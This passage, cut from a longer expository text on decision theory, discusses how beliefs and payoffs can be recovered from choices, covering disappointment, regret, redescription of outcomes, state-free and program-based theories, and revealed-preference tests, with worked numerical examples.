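Information can also affect payoffs without changing anything else that happens to the agent. Suppose the patient considering a medical test has a 0.9 probability of being healthy, and there is no treatment for the illness. Good news would bring relief worth 2, bad news would bring dread worth −30, and not knowing is worth 0. The test's expected payoff is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 30 = −1.2, so she declines it even if it's free. If a treatment raised her payoff after bad news by 20, to −10, the test would be worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 and she would take the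 test.

Someone whose utility depends only on her health and treatment has no reason to refuse a free test, because she can always ignore the result. In the first version of his paper, Skiadas defined affinity for information and aversion to it, and related them to recursive utility, in which the value of a plan at any date depends on consumption at that date and on the value of the rest of the plan.

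### Two assumptions that lead back to expected utility

Skiadas's theory reduces to ordinary subjective expected utility under two assumptions, separability and state-independence. Both require acts to have an objective structure, meaning that an outsider can record what each act yields in each state. For the tickets, the record would be a sum of money for heads and a sum for tails.

Under separability, the payoff u(x, s) depends only on the state s and what act x yields in that state, c, so it can be written as w(s, c). Tickets A and B would then have the same payoff on tails, so Ruth violates separability. The patient does too if the record lists only her treatment, because taking a test that leads to no treatment would look the same as not taking it.

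State-independence then reduces w(s, c) to w(c), so the value of an act is Σ p(s)w(x(s)), as in Savage's theory. If money is worth less to Mr. Smith after his wife's death, he violates state-independence but can still satisfy separability. Cross-event comparisons can contradict state-independence, but not Savage's convention.

### How little coherence demands of choices

The more of these assumptions we drop, the less the theory restricts the agent's choices. In 1998, Grant and colleagues compared Skiadas's framework with Savage's and found that coherence alone places almost no restriction on the agent's overall ranking of acts.

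Any overall ranking, however odd, satisfies coherence if it is also used as the ranking on every event, because the rankings on two events and on their union are then identical. For example, someone who prefers a sure $10 to a sure $20 can be coherent, as long as she also prefers the $10 on heads and on tails.

The additive formula is just as open to this charge if the observer sees only overall choices. One can give an act the same payoff in every state, equal to its overall value, and the average will equal that value under any probability. The richness condition excludes this solution, since no act could match the museum in the rain and the hike on a dry day if the ranking of acts were the same for every event. But many other solutions remain. If heads and tails are equally likely, one can raise an act's payoff on heads by any amount and lower its payoff on tails by the same amount without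 changing its overall value.

Grant and colleagues call coherence an "external" restriction because it connects several rankings. Decomposability, which they developed in *Decomposable Choice Under Uncertainty* (Grant, Kajii and Polak, 2000), is "internal" because it concerns a single ranking of Savage's acts. Roughly, it requires that if replacing act f with act g only on an event E would not improve f, and replacing it only outside E would not improve it either, then g is not better than f.

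For example, suppose an agent hates uncertainty so much that she prefers nothing to a ticket that pays $10 only on heads or only on tails, but she still prefers a sure $10 to nothing. This violates decomposability, because if she starts with nothing, adding $10 on either side alone makes her worse off, while adding it on both makes her better off. Her choices among the four tickets are enough to show this. The same choices are compatible with coherence, because she could rank the tickets in the same order on heads and on tails.

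Grant and colleagues also prove that Skiadas's notion of disappointment aversion neither implies nor follows from the standard notions for overall preferences. The standard notions compare the better and worse results of one act, whereas Skiadas's condition compares two acts on an event where they have the same result. Ruth's tickets can illustrate both claims.

Suppose an agent values tickets A and B at 30 and 10, as Ruth does, but ranks them on every event as she does overall. This agent's choices show standard disappointment aversion, since she values ticket A at less than its average of $45. But she ranks ticket A above ticket B even on tails, so she violates Skiadas's condition.

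For the other half, suppose an agent feels both elation and disappointment. When a result exceeds the act's overall value, her payoff rises by three times the excess, and when it falls short, her payoff drops by the shortfall. Ticket A then has an overall value of 60, with payoffs of 90 + 3 × 30 = 180 on heads and 0 − 60 = −60 on tails. Ticket B has an overall value of 20 and a payoff of −20 on tails. She ranks ticket B above ticket A on tails, so she satisfies Skiadas's condition. But she would rather have ticket A than a sure $50, so on the standard definition she seeks elation.

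### What the extra rankings can refute

These results show that overall choices alone cannot test Skiadas's theory very far. But the theory's data also include the agent's rankings on each event, so the results don't show that it rules nothing out. Ruth prefers the museum in the rain and the hike on a dry day, so copying one ranking to every event would misdescribe her. A person who did have the same ranking on every event would have to prefer ticket A to ticket B supposing the coin lands tails.

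The additive and averaging formulas can also be refuted. An agent who gives extra weight to the worse of two results can violate the additive formula, and the matinee example conflicted with the averaging formula because it implied a different probability of rain. Feelings such as disappointment do not generally excuse these failures. Suppose an observer asks Ruth what sure loss would be as bad as holding each ticket if the coin lands tails. If sure sums are worth their face value to her on both heads and tails, she should answer $30 for ticket A and $10 for ticket B. If she instead says $18 for ticket B, but still values it at 10 overall and at 30 on heads, her values for that ticket imply a probability of heads of 28/48, or about 0.58. Ticket A still implies 0.5, so no single probability fits both tickets.

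If only choices count as evidence, the theory rules nothing out unless it also includes separability or some other link between the rankings on events and what the acts yield. It does rule things out, even without such a link, once we also accept Ruth's answers to questions as evidence.

### Broome's argument about finer descriptions

We dealt with regret by splitting each act in two, and the fact that this alone removed a cycle raises a more general worry. The philosopher John Broome presses this worry in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with an example that Mamou (2018) analyses in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Maurice prefers staying home to going to Rome, and going to Rome to mountaineering. But when he has to choose between mountaineering and staying home, he goes mountaineering. His preferences look cyclical, but Maurice explains that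 staying home would seem cowardly if he had turned down the mountains. "Home instead of Rome" and "home instead of mountaineering" are therefore different outcomes for him, and he can rank the first above Rome, Rome above mountaineering, and mountaineering above the second.

Broome objects that one could treat any cycle this way. If any difference may count as making two outcomes distinct, transitivity no longer excludes any pattern of choices. He offers two remedies. The first is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Under the second, we may distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but the agent must be indifferent between them unless there is a rational basis for a preference.

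Moderate Humeans follow David Hume in holding that reason can require preferences to be consistent but cannot condemn any single preference, so they can accept neither remedy. Broome concludes that they must either allow every pattern of practical preferences or give up their view.

The philosopher James Dreier's reply resembles the defence of Skiadas. He would ask Maurice to compare "home instead of Rome" with mountaineering. Nobody could offer Maurice this choice, because staying home would then be an alternative to mountaineering rather than to Rome. But his new ranking commits him to preferring "home instead of Rome", and if he doesn't, the redescription fails.

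Mamou objects that people whose preferences make sense can fail the test. His character Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice, but because Rome makes her homesick if she could have stayed home. She prefers mountaineering to staying home even when the alternative to home was Rome, so she fails Dreier's test. Another character, Alanis, passes it, although the preference it tests does not explain her cycle.

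Mauricette's case is a good objection to using one fixed comparison for everybody, but a weaker objection to testing redescriptions in general. Her explanation distinguishes two trips to Rome rather than two ways of staying home. It commits her to ranking mountaineering above "Rome instead of home", and she might not rank them that way. Mamou also objects that an agent might have to examine a great many impractical comparisons before she could claim to be rational. With three options offered in pairs, there are only six outcomes to compare, but the number grows quickly with larger menus.

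His own view is that standard decision theory assumes a description that already captures everything relevant to the agent, and that a separate theory of representation is needed to determine whether the description is legitimate. This division suits the project of deriving payoffs, because an observer who wants to know what Maurice values has no reason to exclude his fear of looking cowardly, even if that fear is irrational. Broome's argument is much stronger against someone who wants to use the axioms to determine which preferences are rational.

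### Disappointment with the outcomes given

Baccelli and Mongin doubt that principles like Broome's solve the problem. They propose testing a redescription by developing it into a full theory and checking what follows. They apply this test to a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, with prizes in millions of French francs. Allais thought it reasonable to choose the certain 100 over the first gamble below, but also to choose the 10 per cent chance of 500 over the 11 per cent chance of 100. This combination violates expected utility theory.

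Ruth's rule for disappointment does. Suppose the utilities of 0, 100 and 500 million francs are 0, 100 and 115, β is 1 as before, and the rule applies to utilities instead of money.

| Lottery | Expected utility | Value with disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 100 for certain | 100 | 100 |
| 10% chance of 500, 89% chance of 100, 1% chance of nothing | 100.5 | 99.5 |
| 11% chance of 100, otherwise nothing | 11 | 5.8 |
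| 10% chance of 500, otherwise nothing | 11.5 | 6.1 |

Winning nothing has a payoff of about −99.5 in the second lottery but only about −6 in the last, because Ruth never expected much from the last one. Her disappointment is enough to reverse the first choice but not the second.

Baccelli and Mongin conclude that developing the redescription with theories of regret or disappointment can either preserve the axiom that Allais attacked or reproduce his choices, but not both. The example fits this conclusion, since Ruth's payoffs average over the states but her ranking of lotteries over money violates the axiom. Schwarz would rather constrain utility than change the averaging rule, but allows that Baccelli and Mongin may be right to call this approach "utterly unpractical" for regret. It looks practical enough for disappointment, since a utility for money and the single number β determine every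 payoff.

Gul's version of the rule leaves the outcomes as they are and changes how the agent combines them. An act's value is the level at which the expected gain above it equals 1 + β times the expected shortfall below it. With β = 1, ticket A is worth 30, because the expected gain above 30 is 0.5 × 60 = 30, which is twice the expected shortfall of 0.5 × 30 = 15. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory from money to outcomes of any kind and gives it an explicit axiom about disappointment.

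Suppose the agent is indifferent between acts X and Y, and a third act W disappoints her in exactly the same states as X. The axiom requires her to like an equal mixture of W and Y at least as much as an equal mixture of W and X. For example, let X and W both be ticket A, and let Y pay $90 on tails. Mixing X with W gives her ticket A, worth 30. If she values money at face value, mixing Y with W gives her $45 whichever way the coin lands, so that mixture can't disappoint her.

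The theory makes a prediction that an experimenter can check with a few choices. For any two outcomes, there is an event for which the agent is indifferent between an outcome whose utility is halfway between theirs and a bet that yields the better of the two if the event occurs and the worse if it doesn't. Bellini and colleagues prove that this event must have probability (1 + β)/(2 + β), whatever the two outcomes are. For Ruth, that probability is two thirds. If it were two thirds for sums of money but three quarters for holidays, their theory would be wrong about her.

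The experimenter can find an outcome halfway between two others in utility without knowing Ruth's utilities. Using fair coins, he first finds that she considers $30 for certain as good as a toss between $90 and nothing. He then finds that $50 is as good to her as a toss between $90 and $30, and $10 as good as a toss between $30 and nothing. The theory implies that $30 lies halfway in utility between $50 and $10, so he can look for the event on which a bet between $50 and $10 is as good to her as $30 for certain.

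Bellini and colleagues also connect the rule to learning. If someone revises an estimate after each result and gives negative surprises 1 + β times the weight of positive ones, the estimate converges to Gul's value. For example, if negative surprises count double and the estimate for ticket A is 30, the surprise of +60 on heads balances the surprise of −30 on tails. They relate this to neuroscience evidence on how people learn from rewards. This connection makes the rule more plausible as psychology, but it is not evidence that the axioms hold.

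This approach can test more using ordinary choices than Skiadas's can, but it brings back Savage's constant acts. In one of the paper's examples, a person must choose between running, strength training and rock climbing before knowing how busy her week will be. Climbing brings exhilaration in a quiet week and frustration in a busy one. The theorem requires her to rank every act that assigns finitely many outcomes to the states, including one that brings the exhilaration of a long climb in a week when she has no time to climb.

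Ruth's ordinary choices also don't show why she avoids the risk. Bellini and colleagues prove that a disappointment-averse agent makes the same choices as someone who multiplies the odds of the disappointing states by 1 + β and then averages ordinary utilities. On the second description, Ruth treats tails as twice as likely as heads, and ticket A is worth a third of 90, or 30, as before. Asking her which ticket she would rather hold if the coin lands tails would help to decide between the two descriptions. Both tickets pay nothing in that case, so she should be indifferent if she only exaggerates the odds of losing, but she should prefer ticket B if she feels the disappointment.

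## Theories that start from effects, money or programs

Skiadas's theory can describe disappointment and regret, but an observer has to ask people how they rank acts on each event. Bellini and colleagues need only choices, but they have to list the outcomes first. Other theories also rely on choices, without listing everything an act might bring. They start from effects that an outsider can see (such as an illness), sums of money, or written instructions.

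One example can illustrate all of these theories. Nora may have a heart attack in the coming year. She can lower the risk by exercising, which she dislikes, and she can buy insurance that pays her money if she has a heart attack.

### Effects that people can influence

In *Subjective Expected Utility Theory without States of the World* (2006), Karni replaces states with effects. An effect is an observable result, such as a heart attack or a year of good health. An action, such as exercising, may change how likely the effects are. A bet assigns a sum of money to each effect, so an insurance policy is a bet. The observer sees which combinations of action and bet Nora prefers. In his 2008 theory, Karni gives action a with bet b the value

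U(a, b) = Σ π(θ | a)u(b(θ), θ) + v(a),

where the sum runs over the effects θ. Here π(θ | a) is the probability of θ given the action, u(b(θ), θ) is the utility of the money that the bet pays if θ occurs, and v(a) is what the action is worth to her in itself. Because the probabilities depend on the action, the formula can handle the student deciding whether to study.

Suppose Nora's utility from receiving m thousand dollars is m if she stays healthy and 2m − 40 if she has a heart attack. The heart attack is bad in itself, but it also doubles the value of each dollar to her because she will have to pay for care. If she exercises and believes her risk of a heart attack is 0.2, she will accept a bet that costs her up to $2,500 if she stays healthy and pays her $5,000 if she has a heart attack, since 0.8 × 2.5 = 0.2 × 2 × 5. Someone who put the risk at 1/3 and valued a dollar equally in both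 cases would accept the same bets, so Nora's bets are as ambiguous as Mr. Smith's as long as her action is fixed.

Karni removes the ambiguity by looking for constant utility bets, which make Nora equally well off whichever effect occurs. To find them, he lets her learn something before she acts, such as a cholesterol reading. She then ranks strategies, which specify an action and a bet for every possible observation, including the case in which she learns nothing new. Suppose that after a high reading she puts her risk at 0.4 if she rests and 0.2 if she exercises, and after a low reading at 0.1 and 0.05. The effort of exercising lowers her utility by 3. The table shows her net gain from exercising if someone gives her a free policy.

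| Payout after a heart attack | Gain from exercising after a high reading | Gain from exercising after a low reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | −1 |
| $10,000 | 1 | −2 |
| $20,000 | −3 | −3 |
| $30,000 | −7 | −4 |

Without a policy, a heart attack makes Nora worse off by 40. After a high reading, exercise lowers the risk by 0.2, which is worth 8 to her, or 5 after subtracting the effort. With a payout of $20,000, she is as well off after a heart attack as in good health. Lowering the risk is then worth nothing to her, so only the effort matters, and it is the same after either reading. An observer who knows none of these numbers can therefore look for the payout at which the reading no longer affects how strongly she wants to exercise.

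He can measure that strength by finding a change elsewhere in her plan that just makes up for having to exercise, for instance in the bet she would hold if she learned nothing new. This is conjoint measurement with observations in place of events, and Karni accordingly needs at least three observations, counting "nothing new" as one of them. The value of a whole strategy is

Σ μ(x)[Σ π(θ | x, a)u(b(θ), θ) + v(a)],

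where the outer sum runs over the observations x, a and b are the action and the bet planned for x, and μ(x) is the probability of x. This probability doesn't depend on the action, because the observation comes first.

A bet that pays $10,000 in good health and $25,000 after a heart attack also has constant utility, since both outcomes are worth 10 to Nora. It pays $10,000 more in good health and $5,000 more after a heart attack than the bet that pays nothing and $20,000, so these two increases must be equally valuable to her. She will give up only $2,500 in good health, a quarter of the $10,000, for $5,000 after a heart attack. She must therefore think a heart attack is a quarter as likely as good health, which gives the correct probability of 0.2 for a heart attack.

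The two constant utility bets serve the same purpose as the two matches between events that fixed Ruth's probability of rain. But Ruth had to compare a rainy Saturday with a dry one by introspection, whereas Nora reveals her matches by choosing between plans that someone could offer her. The bets also make Savage's convention about constant acts testable. If the convention were true of Nora, receiving the same sum with or without a heart attack would be a constant utility bet, and the two numbers in the table's top row would be equal.

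The method works only if some action changes the risk. If exercise made no difference to Nora's heart, both columns would show −3 in every row, and every payout would look like a constant utility bet. Karni proves that the probabilities are unique only if the actions influence the effects enough to rule out all rival descriptions. An observer of Mr. Smith would therefore have to watch not only his bets on the operation but also a choice that affects Mrs. Smith's chances, such as the choice of a surgeon. Karni also acknowledges that constant utility bets may not exist. Mr. Smith has no such bet if no sum could make up for his wife's death.

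Karni's theory requires a list of effects, a scale of money and several restrictions on taste, but not a list of everything an act brings. One axiom requires that, given an effect, how strongly Nora prefers one sum of money to another does not depend on her action or on what she has learned. Given an effect, her payoff depends only on the money she receives and the disutility of her action, so the theory cannot represent Ruth's disappointment with a losing ticket.

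Information also has no value in itself. Suppose both readings are equally likely and Nora has no insurance. Without the reading, she would exercise, for an expected utility of −8. With it, she would exercise only if it were high, for an expected utility of −7.5, so she would pay about $435 to learn it. With the $20,000 payout, she would never exercise, and the reading would be worth nothing to her. Neither calculation accounts for the dread of bad news that led the patient to decline a free test.

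### Betting rates for money

Nau (2005), in *Bayesianism without priors, acts without consequences*, starts from finite sets of states and strategies, together with allocations of money, and represents preferences as a sum over states. The value of money can depend on both the state and the strategy, and Nau does not try to separate belief from taste. The model accounts for everything else that happens to Nora, including the heart attack, only through this dependence, so nobody has to define the consequences and she never has to rank situations that could not arise.

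An observer can learn Nora's betting rates from her choices. If she exercises and puts her risk at 0.2, she will pay up to 33 cents for a small bet that pays a dollar after a heart attack. In general, if p(s) is the probability of state s and m(s) is the value of an extra dollar there, her rate for s is

q(s) = p(s)m(s) / Σ p(t)m(t),

where the sum runs over all states t. For Nora this is (0.2 × 2)/(0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1), or one third. Economists call such rates risk-neutral probabilities, because a person who had these probabilities and valued every dollar equally would bet at the same rates.

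Nora's rate can change even if her beliefs don't. If insurance covered all the costs of her care, a further dollar might be worth no more to her after a heart attack than in good health. Her rate would then fall to 0.2. The rates are precise, but they hold only given the money she already has in each state.

Nau argues that decision analysis and game theory can use these rates alone, because in many situations the rates change with evidence exactly as probabilities do. Suppose a scan result is three times as likely if Nora is going to have a heart attack as if she isn't. By Bayes' rule, her odds on a heart attack rise from 1:4 to 3:4. Her betting odds start at 1:2, because each dollar counts double after a heart attack, and they rise to 3:2. An observer can calculate the new betting odds by tripling the old ones, without knowing what she believed before the scan.

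Nau limits the rule to cases where the person has no intrinsic interest in the experiment and cannot influence its result, given whether the hypothesis is true. The rule may not apply to a patient who dreads the scan, since bad news could change what money is worth to her.

He places his theory in the tradition of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who defined probability through betting rates, and of the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu, who analysed markets for claims that pay in only one state. His position is convincing for anyone who wants to trade with Nora or predict her bets, but it does not help her doctor, who wants to know whether she underestimates her risk. A rate of one third might suggest that she overestimates it, even though she thinks it is 0.2 and expects to need the money.

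### Programs as objects of choice

Nora's plan to exercise only after a high reading is a small program: if the reading is high, then exercise, else rest. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, make such programs the objects of choice. They start with a finite set of tests, which are statements such as "the reading is high", and a finite set of primitive choices, such as exercising and resting. A program can contain other programs, and in a richer version of the language it can also include a coin toss. The observer constructs both the states and the outcomes from the language and Nora's ranking of the programs.

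An atom is a complete set of answers to the tests. One test gives two atoms, here a high reading and a low one, and n logically unrelated tests give 2ⁿ. Nora may also accept some statements about the world as true, and these rule out some atoms. Each program selects one primitive choice at every remaining atom.

The main axiom, cancellation, concerns two lists of programs of the same length. Suppose the two lists select each primitive choice equally often at every atom. If every program in the first list except the last ranks at least as high as its counterpart in the second, then the last must not rank above its counterpart.

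| First list | Second list |
|---|---|
| Always exercise | Exercise only after a high reading |
| Always rest | Exercise only after a low reading |

Here, both lists select exercise once and rest once after each reading. So if Nora ranks "always exercise" at least as high as "exercise only after a high reading", she must rank "exercise only after a low reading" at least as high as "always rest". The two programs in each comparison differ only in whether she exercises after a low reading. Someone who likes a fixed routine might prefer both always exercising and always resting to either mixed program, which would violate cancellation.

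Longer lists impose further conditions. For example, lists of three programs yield the Thomsen condition. Cancellation excludes every contradiction that a series of equal steps could reveal, so it works for a finite set of programs and does not require Skiadas's rich set of acts.

Blume and colleagues prove that a complete ranking of programs has an expected utility representation if and only if it satisfies cancellation. The proof first gives each primitive choice a number V at each atom, so that programs with higher totals rank higher. If both readings are equally likely and Nora has no insurance, these numbers could be:

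| Primitive choice | V after a high reading | V after a low reading |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | −5.5 | −2.5 |
| Rest | −8 | −2 |

Exercising only after a high reading then has a total of −7.5, always exercising −8, always resting −10, and exercising only after a low reading −10.5. These numbers are payoffs weighted by probability. The proof separates the two by assigning each atom any positive probability and dividing V by it. Each outcome is an atom paired with a choice, such as "exercising after a high reading". If a high reading has probability 0.5, this outcome has a utility of −11, and if the probability is 0.1, the utility is −55. The ranking is the same in both cases.

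The numbers V are not unique either. Nora's ranking of the four programs shows only that exercise helps after a high reading, hurts after a low one, and helps more than it hurts. If programs can also include coin tosses, the expected utility of each program becomes unique except for its zero and unit, but the probability of a high reading remains arbitrary. Blume and colleagues concede that talk of beliefs and desires makes sense here only if something outside the theory justifies the choice of outcomes. Their outcomes are the ones we would get by applying redescription fully, with the state and the act written into each.

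Nora can satisfy cancellation without ranking every pair of programs. If she cannot rank some pairs, a slightly stronger form of the axiom yields a set of probabilities or a set of utilities. One program then ranks at least as high as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every member of the set. A single utility also suffices if each state specifies how she would settle the comparisons she leaves open. Her indecision then looks like uncertainty about her own preferences.

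### When two descriptions mean the same thing

Programs can distinguish two descriptions of the same event. Blume and colleagues give the example of a 1982 experiment by McNeil and others on the choice between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One group read that 90 of 100 surgical patients survive the operation and its aftermath, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years. For radiation the figures were 100, 77 and 22. Another group read the same facts as numbers of deaths. Eighteen per cent of those who read about survival preferred radiation, compared with 44 per cent of those who read about deaths.

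In Savage's theory, a person who ranks the treatments differently under the two descriptions is inconsistent, since both describe the same event. In the constructive theory, "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" are separate tests. A person who has not noticed that they are equivalent can rank the treatments differently and still satisfy cancellation. If she accepts the equivalence, the atoms in which one test is true and the other false disappear, and she must be indifferent between programs that differ only in this wording.

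This flexibility raises Broome's charge against redescription, that it could make almost any behavior look rational. In a later version of the paper, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021) cite a 2016 result by the economist Konrad Grabiszewski that makes the charge more precise. In a finite problem, if preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy a monotonicity condition, there is always some set of states and outcomes on which those preferences maximize expected utility. Expected utility therefore has little empirical content until someone fixes what the states and outcomes mean.

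The constructive theory instead fixes the tests and the primitive choices, so cancellation can fail, as it does for the lover of routine. An observer could make her choices satisfy cancellation by treating "always exercise" as a new primitive choice, but he would have to justify doing so separately. The theory's predictions therefore depend on the language he uses to describe her options.

### What people think their actions cause

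A program specifies what Nora does, but not what she thinks will change as a result. Adam Bjorndahl and Joseph Halpern addressed this in *Language-Based Decisions* (2021), where an action makes some statement true. They use the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis's view that what would happen if a statement were true is what happens in the most similar world where it is true. If Nora makes her cholesterol low, the result is the world most similar to the actual one in which it is low. Their theorem derives such a model from her preferences between actions.

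Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, derive a causal model instead, in which equations determine some variables from others and from outside factors. An intervention sets one or more variables directly and leaves the other equations in place. A person ranks interventions and programs built from them, such as "if unemployment is high, then lower the interest rate". Halpern and Piermont use this ranking to construct the equations, a probability over the outside factors and a utility for each complete setting of the variables. These settings serve as outcomes, so the theory needs no separate list of outcomes, though it still requires the variables to be given.

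An agent's indifference between policies reveals her causal beliefs. Suppose a central banker is indifferent, in given circumstances, between setting the interest rate at 5 per cent and doing so while also fixing unemployment at 6 per cent. She presumably expects the interest rate alone to bring unemployment to 6 per cent.

The theorem adds four axioms to cancellation:

| Axiom | What it requires |
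|---|---|
| Model uniqueness | Given the outside factors, at most one setting of all the variables is possible in the person's view |
| Definiteness | After any intervention, every other variable has some value that it would make no difference to fix |
| Centeredness | Setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing |
| Recursivity | No variable affects itself through a chain of other variables |

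Model uniqueness means the central banker has no doubts about the equations. If she is unsure whether interest rates affect unemployment, the observer has to represent that doubt as an outside factor.

She would also be indifferent about fixing unemployment at 6 per cent if she did not care about unemployment, so the equations are not always unique. Halpern and Piermont prove that they are unique, for all outside factors that matter to the person, exactly when only one value of each variable passes the indifference test. The observer can discover only those causal beliefs that bear on something the person cares about.

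The theorem identifies the equations more securely than the probability. Interventions never change the outside factors, and the utility can depend on those factors, so the familiar trade-off between probability and utility remains. We can use the theorem to infer that the central banker thinks higher interest rates raise unemployment during a recession, but still not know how likely she thinks a recession is.

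Halpern and Piermont expect their approach to differ more from Bjorndahl and Halpern's when actions come in sequence. In a causal model, setting one variable and then another has the same result in either order. In the closest-world approach, the order can matter because the first action moves the person to a different world, and different worlds may be closest to that one. Bjorndahl and Halpern studied such sequences in a 2023 paper.

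### One insurance decision

Suppose Nora has had a high reading and an insurer offers her a policy with a $6,000 premium that pays $20,000 if she has a heart attack. The insurer also considers a smaller policy with a $3,000 premium that pays $12,000. The table uses Nora's utilities from before and assumes the insurer agrees with her about the risks.

| Nora's choice | Expected utility | Insurer's average profit |
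|---|---|---|
| No policy, exercise | −11 | 0 |
| No policy, rest | −16 | 0 |
| $20,000 policy, exercise | −10.2 | $2,000 |
| $20,000 policy, rest | −8.4 | −$2,000 |
| $12,000 policy, exercise | −9.8 | $600 |
| $12,000 policy, rest | −10.6 | −$1,800 |

If the insurer offers the large policy, Nora buys it and stops exercising, and the insurer loses money on average. If it offers only the small policy, she buys that and keeps exercising, and both sides gain. Karni's theory lets the insurer calculate this from her probabilities and utilities. If a new study changed her opinion of how much exercise helps, the insurer could work out what she would do by changing only the probabilities.

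In Nau's theory, Nora's betting rate on a heart attack is one third if she exercises and four sevenths if she rests. She would pay up to about $6,670 for the large policy in the first case and $11,430 in the second. His representation can also rank the six options, because it values money separately for each strategy. An insurer with its own medical statistics needs only this information to choose between the two policies. But the rates don't show whether Nora buys insurance because she thinks a heart attack is likely or because she would need the money.

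Blume and colleagues take Nora's decision to buy a policy to show only that she ranks "buy" above "don't buy". They suggest that sums of money are a natural set of outcomes for insurance, and they prove a separate theorem for outcomes given in advance. The theorem requires a best and a worst outcome, and the person must rank lotteries over outcomes in the same way whatever the tests show. Nora meets this last condition because she ranks lotteries by the average sum they pay, whether or not she has a heart attack. If she exercises, however, the theorem assigns a heart attack a probability of one third. This is her betting rate, which the theorem treats as her belief because it assigns each sum the same value whether or not she has a heart attack, as Savage's convention did.

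The constructive theory has an advantage when the wording of a policy affects what people will pay. In a 1993 study by Johnson and others, people offered a higher premium for hypothetical insurance covering hospitalisation for "any disease or accident" than for "any reason", although the second policy covers everything the first does. Karni and Nau define bets on effects or states the observer has already identified, so a buyer who prefers the narrower policy at the same price seems to prefer less money to more. Blume and colleagues can treat the two phrases as different tests and attribute the higher premium to a logical connection the buyer has missed.

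## What choices alone can reveal

An observer who cannot question Ruth may still be able to watch what she does. Before some Saturdays she hears nothing about the weather, and before others she hears a reliable forecast, which may be only that it will stay dry. The observer records each forecast and whether she then visits the museum or goes hiking. He sees how she compares these acts given the same event, but never how she compares an act given one event with an act given another. Even an unlimited record can therefore determine only the differences between the weighted payoffs of her acts, up to a common unit.

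Ruth's record is a guide to her advance rankings only if the forecast changes her beliefs and nothing else. We can assume this about Ruth, but not about the patient who wanted a test for the relief it would bring.

### Choices as inequalities

Suppose Saturday can be rainy, calm or windy, and the observer has recorded four choices.

| What Ruth has learned | What she chooses |
|---|---|
| It will rain | Museum |
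| It will be dry and calm | Hike |
| It will be dry and windy | Museum |
| Nothing | Hike |

If she chooses x over y after learning event F, then

Σ V(x, s) > Σ V(y, s),

where both sums run over the states s in F and V(x, s) is the weighted payoff of x in s. Every observed choice therefore gives a linear inequality. Let r and w be the museum's advantage over the hike in the rain and in the wind, and let c be the hike's advantage over the museum in calm weather. The record says that r, c and w are all above 0 and that c is greater than r + w.

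A linear program, a standard method of calculation, either finds numbers that satisfy such a list or proves there are none. It cannot handle strict inequalities directly, so the observer requires each difference to be at least 1 instead of above 0. This excludes no behavior, because multiplying any solution with positive differences by a large enough number makes every difference at least 1. The four conditions become r ≥ 1, c ≥ 1, w ≥ 1 and c − r − w ≥ 1, and the program might return any row of this table.

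| Museum's advantage in the rain (r) | Museum's advantage in the wind (w) | Hike's advantage in calm weather (c) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 | 8 | 10 |

The middle row is correct, apart from the unit. Ruth's payoff of 4 from the museum on a dry day is the probability-weighted average of 3 in calm weather and 6 in wind. The hike is worth 10 to her in calm weather and 4 in wind. Her probabilities are 0.25 for rain, 0.25 for wind and 0.5 for calm, so the weighted advantages are 2, 0.5 and 3.5 respectively, which are half the numbers in the table.

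To find the range of solutions, the observer can set c to 1 and use the program to find the largest and smallest possible r and w. Each can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, as long as their sum stays below 1. He cannot tell from the record whether the museum's advantage in the rain is almost as large as the hike's in calm weather or a tiny fraction of it. But all the solutions give the same predictions for the three events he has not observed. Ruth will hike if she learns only that it will be "rain or calm" or "calm or wind", and visit the museum if she learns that it will be "rain or wind".

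If there is no solution, the program returns a proof in the form of observed inequalities that add up to a contradiction. Suppose Leo, who can also go to the cinema, makes these four choices:

| What Leo has learned | What he chooses |
|---|---|
| Rain or wind | Museum |
| Calm | Museum |
| Calm or wind | Cinema |
| Rain | Cinema |

Adding the first two inequalities gives the museum a higher total than the cinema over all three states, but adding the other two gives the cinema the higher total. No combination of probabilities and payoffs can therefore explain all four choices.

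The test assumes that choices express strict preferences. If Leo may have been indifferent each time, the observer can assign all his acts the same payoff everywhere, which fits any record of choices. The observer could rule out indifference by checking whether Leo would give up a little money to keep the option he chose.

### Plans that survive one more observation

Programs like this can test any finite record, but they don't show what kind of behavior passes. Economists have looked for a simpler condition. Green and Park (1993), in *Bayes Contingent Plans*, start with acts and sequences of observations, without using consequences. A contingent plan lists the acts an agent would be willing to choose after each possible sequence. In their example, someone can go to a concert, go to the opera or stay at home, but doesn't know which of two operas is on. She is inclined to go to the opera,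 but whichever one the newspaper announces, she would then rather stay at home.

Her plan breaks their consistency condition, which has three parts:

- After every sequence of observations, the agent is willing to choose at least one act.
- If she would be willing to choose an act after every possible next observation, she is willing to choose it now.
- If there is such an act, she is not willing now to choose any act that she would reject after some next observation.

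This is close to coherence, but applies to choices instead of complete rankings. Anyone who maximizes expected utility satisfies it, because the value of an act now is the average of its values after the next observation. If staying at home is better than the opera after either announcement, it must also be better beforehand.

The condition excludes some well-known alternatives to expected utility. In the weighted-utility theory of the economist Chew Soo Hong, the agent gives some payoffs extra weight when averaging. Suppose the two operas are equally likely. Going to the opera has a payoff of 1 if it is the first and 3 if it is the second, while staying at home has payoffs of 2 and 4. If payoffs of 2 and 3 count four times as much as payoffs of 1 and 4, the weighted average is (1 + 4 × 3)/5 = 2.6 for the opera and (4 × 2 + 4)/5 = 2.4 for staying at home. The agent prefers the opera now but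 will prefer to stay at home after either announcement.

Green and Park prove that an agent's plan is consistent if she always minimizes her greatest possible loss or regret and the plan names a single act each time. An observer who sees only a consistent plan therefore cannot tell whether the agent weighs probabilities or considers only the worst case.

### Where the condition is enough

Green and Park also claimed the converse, that expected utility can explain every consistent plan. *A Parsimonious Theory of Evidence-Based Choice* (Borhani and Green, 2016) reports that Eran Shmaya and Leeat Yariv found a gap in the proof and a counterexample to the general claim. Borhani and Green prove a narrower version for plans that assign a single act to each body of evidence.

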